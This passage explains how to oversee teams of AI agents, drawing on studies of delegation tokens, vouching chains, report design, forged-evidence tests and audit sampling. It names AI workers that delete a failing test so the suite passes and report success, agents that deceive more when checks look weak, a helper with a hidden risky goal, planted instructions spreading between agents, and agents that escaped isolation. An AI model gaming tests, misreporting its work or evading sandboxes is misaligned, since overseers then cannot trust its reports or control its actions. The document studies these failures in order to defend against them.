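Three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, met none of them. The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and outside servers, met some. The table gives two answers where the paper contradicts itself.

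| Requirement | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person who granted it | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow a permission | No |
| A stolen credential is useless to the thief | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and passwords change automatically | Partly or no |
| Cancelling a permission takes effect promptly everywhere | Partly or no |
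| A tamper-evident log ties each action to its delegation chain | Partly or no |
| Software outside the model decides what to allow | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills these gaps. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system and that developers can add the missing controls. The result still matters to the clinic because a team built on one of these frameworks with default settings relies on its agents to follow permissions voluntarily.

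Installations can be less secure than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that use the protocol, in which more than 40% offered tools without verifying callers' identities.

They also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each delegation. A check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so a worker making 500 calls would wait about 1.3 milliseconds in total. If the broker ran on another machine, the network trip would take much longer than the check.

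The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked helper could reach an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 if it held the main agent's own credential. The more important result is that the helper's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow as the system grows. The size of the reduction means little, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the figure of 8,100.

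A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the protection depends on how well the system verifies identities. The broker also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it holds. If D is allowed to email vendors, an attacker who controls D's model can have it send a vendor false information. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

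### Vouching for the worker below

Tokens limit what G can do, but the manager also wants to know whether G did its task well. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one it hired. F would monitor G, write a short summary of G's performance, sign it and send it to E. E would check F's work and confirm that F had checked G's. The manager would do the same with E, so it would judge E's ability to supervise instead of inspecting G. An outside body could certify each agent's checking process.

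Suppose F judges G's work correctly 90% of the time, and E passes on a correct account of F's verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, and leaving aside errors that cancel out, the manager gets a correct account of G's work with probability

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Linked errors could raise this to 0.80 at most, because a vouching chain is no more reliable than its least reliable checker. Improving F's reliability from 90% to 99% would raise the result only to 0.79, while improving E's to 99% would raise it to 0.89.

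The result changes if E inspects G's work itself. If F would catch a fault 90% of the time and E 80%, with independent errors, and either can alert the manager, the fault escapes only when both miss it, which happens 2% of the time. But E then repeats F's review, which vouching was meant to avoid.

Signatures don't change these numbers. A signature proves that F wrote the summary and that nobody has altered it since, but F can sign a mistaken or false summary as easily as a true one. An agent may also pass on a helper's summary without examining it, as lead agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests may have done. Tomašev and colleagues argue that in long chains each agent may forward whatever isn't plainly forbidden, and they want agents to question ambiguous requests.

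One proposal would make each agent answerable for everything below it, to give checkers a reason to be careful. If G's error harms the clinic, E can't excuse itself by blaming F. An agent might also have to deposit money before starting and forfeit it if it loses a dispute. At set points in a long chain, an agent would either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and ask the person at the top for new authority. These sanctions can discourage careless checking but not prevent it.

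A more dependable part of the proposal is to delegate a task only if someone can check the result. If a task is too vague or would take too much work to check, the manager splits it until an available test can check each part. F could give G the job "make these 12 login tests pass without editing them", and the harness could protect the test files and run the tests itself, so nobody would have to vouch for the result. "Make the booking page pleasant to use" is harder to split this way, and the manager still depends on somebody's judgment to check it.

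### Workers that belong to other organisations

In the cases discussed so far, one organisation could inspect and stop every agent on the team. Reid and colleagues compare that arrangement with one in which several organisations share an agreed set of rules and another in which agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The companies they consulted in mid-2026 still rarely connected agents on purpose, so much of their analysis concerns the future.

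Suppose again that the clinic rents D from a company that runs D in its own harness. The company writes D's action record and also controls D's settings. If it switches D to another model, the clinic finds out only if their agreement requires the company to disclose the change. The company may also not want to reveal which helpers D uses, because they could be its suppliers.

The clinic also can no longer undo actions by itself. Once D's company has received a file of patient data, or D has accepted a vendor's offer on the clinic's behalf, reversing it takes the other side's cooperation or a legal dispute, both of which are slow compared with the speed at which agents act. The two organisations may also attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised", in which case each agent acts on its own reading and no error appears.

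The clinic can still enforce rules at its own boundary, where its gateway can refuse D's calls to the clinic's systems, limit what data D receives and filter what D sends back. Filtering matters because instructions planted in one organisation's agent can spread to another's through ordinary messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study that counted 506 attempts to plant instructions over a 72-hour period on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

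The clinic needs an agreement to cover what happens inside D's company. Reid and colleagues suggest shared definitions of key terms, joint tests of the combined system and a procedure for settling disputes. The organisations can also run some controls together, such as labels showing the source of each piece of information and a channel that accepts only messages in an agreed format. Software enforces the format, but two organisations can still interpret the same field differently.

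Cancellation is limited in the same way. The clinic can cancel D's token, and the clinic's gateway will refuse D's next call, but D's loop and any helpers keep running until D's company stops them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between separately run agents to future work, but their AgentCap signatures would suit it better than the tokens from Dantuluri and Sundi's broker. Anyone can verify an AgentCap signature with a public key, whereas verifying the broker's tokens requires a secret key that can also be used to create them.

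On the open internet there may be no agreement at all. Reid and colleagues observe that people's personal agents are beginning to use services that companies built for human customers. Once the clinic's website is running, a patient's assistant may try to book an appointment there. The clinic has no contract with the assistant's maker and no record of the assistant's behaviour, so it should give the assistant only the access it gives any unknown visitor.

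## What the manager can learn from reports and how much it must check

The manager decides whether the clinic's website is ready to launch, mostly from workers' reports. Limits on access, spending and delegation restrict what workers can do, but they don't ensure that this decision is right. Even when every enforced rule has held, the manager may lack a fact it needs or believe a claim it should have checked.

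### Reports that fit more than one situation

Suppose C reports that all tests pass. C may have fixed the double-booking fault or deleted the test that revealed it. The report is the same either way, but the manager should launch the site in the first case and hold it back in the second. Heng proves that no amount of reasoning over such a report can guarantee the right choice.

Let Ω(x) be everything the manager observes in situation x, and V(x) the set of acceptable actions there. A policy that always picks an acceptable action exists exactly when

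⋂ V(x), taken over all x with Ω(x) = y, is non-empty for every observation y.

The manager can always act acceptably if and only if, for each observation, all the situations that could lie behind it share at least one acceptable action. This condition is necessary because the manager does the same thing in situations that look the same to it, so its action has to be acceptable in all of them. It is sufficient because the manager can choose the shared action.

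Waiting is often a shared action. If the clinic loses nothing by launching a week later, the manager can safely hold the site back in both cases. But a manager that always waits will also hold back every site that is ready.

Consulting more agents doesn't help if they only talk to each other, because their discussion can't produce a fact that none of them started with. If k situations look alike and each needs a different action, a manager that guesses has a worst-case success rate of at most 1/k. A truthful hint of b bits raises this limit to 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten such situations, one yes-or-no answer raises the limit from 10% to 20%, and the manager needs four answers to be certain.

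These limits concern the worst case. If workers delete the test in one job out of 100, a manager that always launches is right in the other 99, but it launches a faulty site every time a worker deletes the test. Reports are still useful because each one rules out the situations where the worker would have written something else.

### A test with one event hidden

Heng tested what a model does when the deciding fact is missing, using OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 40 tasks. Each task was a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted and reapplied changes to one shared setting, and the model had to name the current version. The last event was one of three operations, each of which would leave a different version current. Heng gave the model every task twice, once with that event visible and once with it blanked out. Guessing would get about 13 of the 40 right.

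The model solved all 40 tasks in every arrangement when the event was visible. The table shows the results when the event was hidden. One task is missing from the majority vote because of a technical error.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 13 of 39 |
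| A search tool that can't show the hidden event | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that can show it | 40 of 40 |
| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

The low scores are expected because the prompt contains no clue to the hidden event. The model did give some warning that it was guessing, as its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45. In 76 of 80 tasks in a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version that was current before the hidden event, as if the event had changed nothing, and it was wrong each time. A manager that made the same assumption would read a missing entry in a report as a sign that nothing had happened.

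A manager that can't tell two situations apart therefore needs to observe something new, such as the contents of the test folder. More thinking or another meeting of agents won't replace that observation.

### Deciding what a report must contain

Heng also describes a way to choose a report's fields. The designer looks for two situations that need different actions but look the same in the current fields, adds the least burdensome field that distinguishes them, and repeats this until no such pair remains. For C's report, the number of tests before and after the work would distinguish a repaired fault from a deleted test. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fields is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in all large cases, but this procedure finds a sufficient set whenever the available fields contain one.

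In 200 simulated purchasing projects, the procedure typically chose three or four of about 12 available fields. It approved no invalid purchases and blocked no valid ones that the full set of fields would have allowed. The purchasing rules changed during each project, and software that applied the new rules to the old fields blocked 2,618 valid purchases. When a project ended with a rule that depended on information none of the fields recorded, the procedure returned "unresolved" instead of approving purchases.

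This simulation used no AI agents, and every field was true. A worker that deletes a test can also enter a false count, and then the manager still can't tell the two situations apart. The harness should therefore fill in the most important fields from the action record.

### True reports that don't fit together

The manager can end up with a faulty product even when every report is true. Heng describes three agents that pass a beam's length along a chain. The first converts metres to millimetres, the second converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and the third converts inches back to metres. Each agent can truthfully report that it converted the figure it received, but a 1-metre beam comes back as 1.016 metres.

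Checking each agent's work separately can miss errors that appear only when the results are combined. In an experiment with real data, agents matched terms that meant the same thing in different vocabularies, and each agent saw only one pair of vocabularies. In 9 of 40 tasks, the combined matches implied that two separate terms in one vocabulary were identical. Checks on each pair caught none of these errors, while a check on the whole network of vocabularies caught all nine. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no such errors.

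The clinic's manager should therefore test the assembled website, for example by making a booking and following it from the patient's page to the database. It can also keep one central copy of shared facts, such as the time zone and appointment lengths, and have each worker check its part against that copy. If workers share facts only through the central copy, checking each worker's part separately is enough.

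### How managers treat a helper's findings

A manager with access to the evidence may still leave the reading to a helper. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this with 180 questions about fictional facts. The answer to each was in a store of files, where they had also planted forged records supporting the wrong answer. Every forgery was visibly flawed, because it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the reference line that all genuine records had.

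Claude Opus 5 managed the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol managed the weaker GPT-5.6-terra in Codex. The table shows how many of the 180 answers were wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and forgery | Manager read the files | Weaker helper read them | Helper with the manager's model read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged expert note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
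| Codex, one forged expert note | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did no harm in these tests when the helper was as capable as the manager. With a weaker helper, the team's error rate moved towards the helper's. Managers could also be fooled when they didn't delegate: GPT-5.6-sol accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 runs when it read the files itself.

Summaries left out some of the warning signs. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it noted their missing reference lines in all 180 runs, but Haiku 4.5's summaries included that warning in only 96 of 180. Working from the summaries, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs without the warning and in 21 of the 96 runs with it, so it sometimes disregarded the warning. The omitted warnings don't fully explain the wrong answers, because with the forged expert note their absence didn't predict wrong answers.

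The sender's role also affected how readily models believed a claim. Wang and Mannby found that models accepted the same false text in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a helper's task, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. A manager that believes nearly half of its peers' false claims is still easy to mislead. In a related comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted a falsehood from a peer but did accept it from a helper.

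In another test, an attacker misled a worker, which then reported its conclusion to a managing agent that had no access to the source. Five models took the manager's role and repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. Heng's theorem explains most of this apparent gullibility. A misled worker's report looked like an honest one, and believing honest workers had led to no errors in 780 trials. When the managers also received the original source, they made no errors, although the workers were still wrong.

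Simple precautions also worked in the real products. In a set of 40 runs, the manager gave 15 wrong answers without any precaution. Requiring the helper to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. With so few runs, the difference is too small to show which precaution works better. The warning is only one sentence long, but it relies on voluntary compliance, whereas software can check that a quotation matches the file.

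### Trust based on a helper's name

A manager of a mixed team may also judge a claim by the model that made it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave AI managers four helpers, one with a hidden risky goal. Only helpers could change files, so the manager's choice of helper determined who could do damage. The managers saw labels describing their helpers, some of which were false. The experiment produced 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of model and harness.

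When another helper's evidence contradicted the risky helper, the managers still followed the risky advice or let the risky helper act in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations. Such failures were a small part of the whole experiment (760 runs), mainly because contradicting evidence often did not reach the manager.

False labels changed whose advice managers sought. Managers obtained the risky helper's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which helpers belonged to the manager's own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the examples Mao and colleagues print, the models behind the helpers changed along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Managers also favoured helpers that really belonged to their own family, giving them about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would.

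Managers adopted unsafe advice 63.8% of the time when they chose how many helpers to ask, and consulting all four cut this to 33.5%. A safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks with dangerous advice but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. When all four helpers had responded, the risk spread through the team's work in 13.4% of tasks if a correction arrived before the first action and in 56.5% if it arrived later.

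Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with one managing model, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although harmful final outcomes became slightly more common in two of the three harnesses. Certifying that the labels were genuine increased harmful outcomes in all three. A verified name may make a claim more persuasive without making it more accurate. Requiring a check before any change helped in two harnesses but made most measures worse in the third, probably because that harness seldom returned a safer response for the manager to compare.

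The clinic could therefore keep workers' names in the log, where they help trace faults, and remove them from the reports the manager compares.

### What closer management costs

Checking takes time away from the rest of a manager's job. Masters and colleagues measured the trade-off in Manager Agent Gym, a simulator with AI workers and simulated human workers. They ran three GPT-5 managers five times on each of 20 projects, such as planning a marketing campaign or preparing a university's accreditation. The first manager assigned every task at the start and stepped back. The second reasoned at each step about what to do and could inspect work, send messages and revise the plan. The third had to take a randomly chosen type of action at each step. Scores run from 0 to 1.

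| Manager | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Reasoned at each step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Took random types of action | 0.135 | 0.432 |

The manager that reasoned at each step respected more constraints but achieved fewer goals than the one that stepped back. It took 46.9 simulated hours on average, and assigning everything at the start was faster in 16 of the 20 projects. Much of the delay came from tasks waiting on simulated people. Stepping back helped most in projects with many separate actions, such as marketing campaigns, while closer management respected constraints better in contract and audit work.

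GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer managers may do better on all three measures. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the manager that reasoned at each step could also change the plan and may have made it worse. Still, the results suggest that constant supervision isn't the safest default. The clinic's manager could wait to check B's page layout until it is finished and inspect A's handling of patient records much more often.

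### How many claims to check

An audit checks selected claims in a report against the action record or the finished work. Suppose a share f of a worker's claims is false, and the manager checks k claims at random from a long report. Each check misses the false claims with probability 1 − f, so all k miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The audit therefore finds at least one false claim with probability

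P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For f = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

| Share of claims that are false | 10 checks | 30 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |

Small audits are good at exposing workers that are often wrong but poor at finding a rare false claim. If exactly one claim in a report of 50 is false, a manager that checks ten claims at random has a 10/50, or 20%, chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, it would have to check 48.

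Even if ten randomly chosen claims all check out, the manager can't confidently rule out that 26% of the worker's claims are false, because a worker with that error rate would still pass all ten checks about 5% of the time.

The formula assumes that the worker can't predict which claims the manager will check, so the manager should draw the sample after the report arrives. It also assumes that every check of a false claim detects it. If a check does so only with probability d, the chance of finding at least one false claim falls to 1 − (1 − df)ᵏ. With d = 0.5, the 65% in the example becomes 40%.

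This kind of audit doesn't find omissions, so the manager should also sample entries from the action record and look for them in the report.

Random sampling lets the manager estimate how reliable a worker is, but the manager should always check the claims that would do the most damage if false. If a fraction f of a worker's claims are false, a false claim would cost H, and a check costs c, then checking is worthwhile when f × H > c, assuming that the check works and comes in time to prevent the loss. If 2% of a worker's claims are false and a check costs 50 cents, the manager should check any claim that would cost more than 25 dollars if false. The manager should check "The test site contains no real patient data" every time, but can leave a claim about the colour of a button to the random sample.

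### When audits deter false reports

Audits can also discourage a worker from filing false reports in the first place. Suppose that a worker gains g from a false report that nobody detects and loses s if the manager catches it. An honest report gains and loses nothing. If the manager audits a share p of reports and an audit always exposes a false one, the worker's expected gain from lying is

(1 − p) × g − p × s

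Lying doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which gives

p ≥ g / (g + s)

If the penalty for being caught is four times what the lie would gain, auditing 20% of reports is enough to deter a worker from lying. If the penalty only equals the gain, the manager has to audit half. When an audit catches a false report only with probability d, the required rate rises to g / (d(g + s)), where g is the gain and s is the penalty. If this exceeds 1, even auditing every report won't deter the worker.

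The formula depends on the worker caring about the penalty. Reid and colleagues argue that dismissal and liability don't deter AI agents, whose identities are transient. A model's run can end before the manager finds the lie in its report. Later copies of the model won't behave differently unless someone puts the finding into their input or uses it in training. If the penalty has no effect on the worker, then s = 0 and the required audit rate is g / g = 1. The manager then has to check everything, which removes the gain from lying without any punishment.

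Audits also can't deter honest mistakes. A worker that omits a failed test because the result is no longer in its input isn't weighing gains against penalties, so a higher penalty won't prevent the omission.

Deterrence may still work in two ways. If D's company hosts D and could lose the clinic's business, the company has a reason to improve its harness or choose a more reliable model. Within a single run, announcing frequent audits might make workers more careful, because workers in the tests by Xu and colleagues deceived more often when the task included signs that checks were weak. A manager would need to test this on its own workers before reducing real checks.

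### Using audits to choose workers

For most AI workers, audits are therefore mainly useful for finding errors and deciding whom to replace. Suppose the manager thinks E is equally likely to be a good worker, with 2% false claims, or a poor one, with 20%, and it checks ten claims. If two are false, a poor worker is about 20 times as likely as a good one to have produced that result, so the manager should be about 95% sure that E is poor. If none are false, a good worker is about 7.6 times as likely to have produced that result, so the manager should be about 88% sure that E is good. It might then give E more freedom but keep auditing, since the maker may update the model.

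Tianmin Shu and Yuandong Tian built M3RL in 2018, before teams of language models were common. Its AI manager couldn't command its workers or directly observe their skills, preferences and intentions. It inferred these traits from what the workers had done, then offered each one a contract with a task and a bonus. Training rewarded the manager for getting valuable work done while paying as little as possible.

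M3RL's inference carries over to language-model workers more easily than its bonuses do. Its workers were simple programs in small simulated worlds, and the experimenters designed them to respond to payments. Promising to pay C may change the text it produces, but nothing guarantees that it will. The M3RL manager also learned from the workers' behaviour rather than from their own accounts of it. A clinic deciding which worker to trust with which task should likewise use test results and action records.

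### Assigning blame for joint work

Suppose two patients arrive for the same appointment. A's server may have accepted both bookings, B's page may have shown a slot that was already taken, or C may have removed the test that would have caught the fault. The manager can't tell from the failure alone which worker to replace.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a related problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, each worker i chooses an effort aᵢ at a private cost vᵢ(aᵢ). Others can see only the team's joint output x, and the team divides the whole of it, so that each worker receives wᵢ(x) and the payments add up to x. A self-interested worker raises its effort until its own extra pay no longer covers the extra cost:

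wᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The best effort for the team as a whole satisfies ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). The two conditions are the same only if wᵢ′(x) = 1, that is, if each worker receives the full value of any extra output. But the payments add up to x, so the wᵢ′(x) add up to 1, and with two or more workers they can't all equal 1. If four workers share equally, each bears the whole cost of its extra effort and gets a quarter of the extra output.

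Holmström's remedy is an outside party that doesn't have to pay out the whole output. It can promise each worker full pay if the team reaches a target and withhold pay from everyone if it doesn't. This restores the incentive without identifying who was at fault, but it again works only if the workers care about pay. The nearest equivalent for the clinic would be to replace all four workers after a failure, which would also remove the good ones.

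Measuring each worker separately is better than measuring only their joint output. Holmström showed that an extra measurement is valuable when it gives information about a worker's effort that the joint output doesn't. The harness can provide such measurements by testing A's server before anyone connects B's page to it, and by recording which worker changed which file. Comparing workers can also help. If C and a second worker independently fail the same task, the task may be too hard or the instructions unclear, in which case replacing C would achieve little.

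Separate measurements won't always show that one agent is at fault. Reid and colleagues point out that some outcomes result from the interaction between agents and have no single point of failure. If A and B each followed a reasonable but different convention for time zones, the manager should keep both workers and have them use the same convention.

### Whether human management methods are enough

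Timothy Lee argued in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025) that methods for managing people, such as audits, contracts and dismissal, should work for AI agents too. He was answering a warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition might force organisations to drop expensive human checks on AI decisions. Lee replied that people have always delegated work to others whose goals may differ from theirs, and have developed good enough ways to supervise it.

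Lee prefers to give each agent access only to what its task needs, let it work in a sandbox, and review the result before using it, rather than approve every step. When he tried Claude Code, he often didn't understand the commands it asked him to approve, grew tired of the requests and gave blanket permission for many of them. Software teams already keep old versions, run automatic tests, have experienced developers review changes, and release changes to a few users first. Some of these methods may work better on AI agents than on employees. An employee does many jobs and needs broad access, but an organisation can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and delete it afterwards.

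Reid and colleagues weren't responding to Lee, but they also think many practices carry over to agents. They list limited permissions, audit trails, checks on suppliers, and separation of duties, which prevents anyone from both proposing and approving an important action. But they argue that other practices depend on human limits. Agents can spread a failure faster than a person can step in. Copies of an agent share its flaws, whereas employees tend to make different mistakes. Agents' messages to each other may become hard for people to read, and the threat of dismissal doesn't restrain agents.

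The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of Lee's methods don't depend on the worker having human motives. A sandbox that blocks access to patient records works even if the worker doesn't fear consequences, and so does a gradual release that at first lets only ten patients use the new booking page. Reid and colleagues' objections apply most strongly to methods that rely on reputation or punishment, and to human review that can't keep up with the agents.

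Lee's case is weaker where it assumes that sandboxes contain agents and that reviewers can judge a result by looking at it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, and a reviewer who sees that all 38 tests pass has no reason to suspect that there used to be 39. The articles in Understanding AI and by Reid and colleagues offer arguments and examples, but no measured comparison of organisations that do and don't use these methods. It would be sensible for the clinic to adopt Lee's controls, automate as many of them as possible, and focus the manager's limited attention on the claims that would do the most damage if false.
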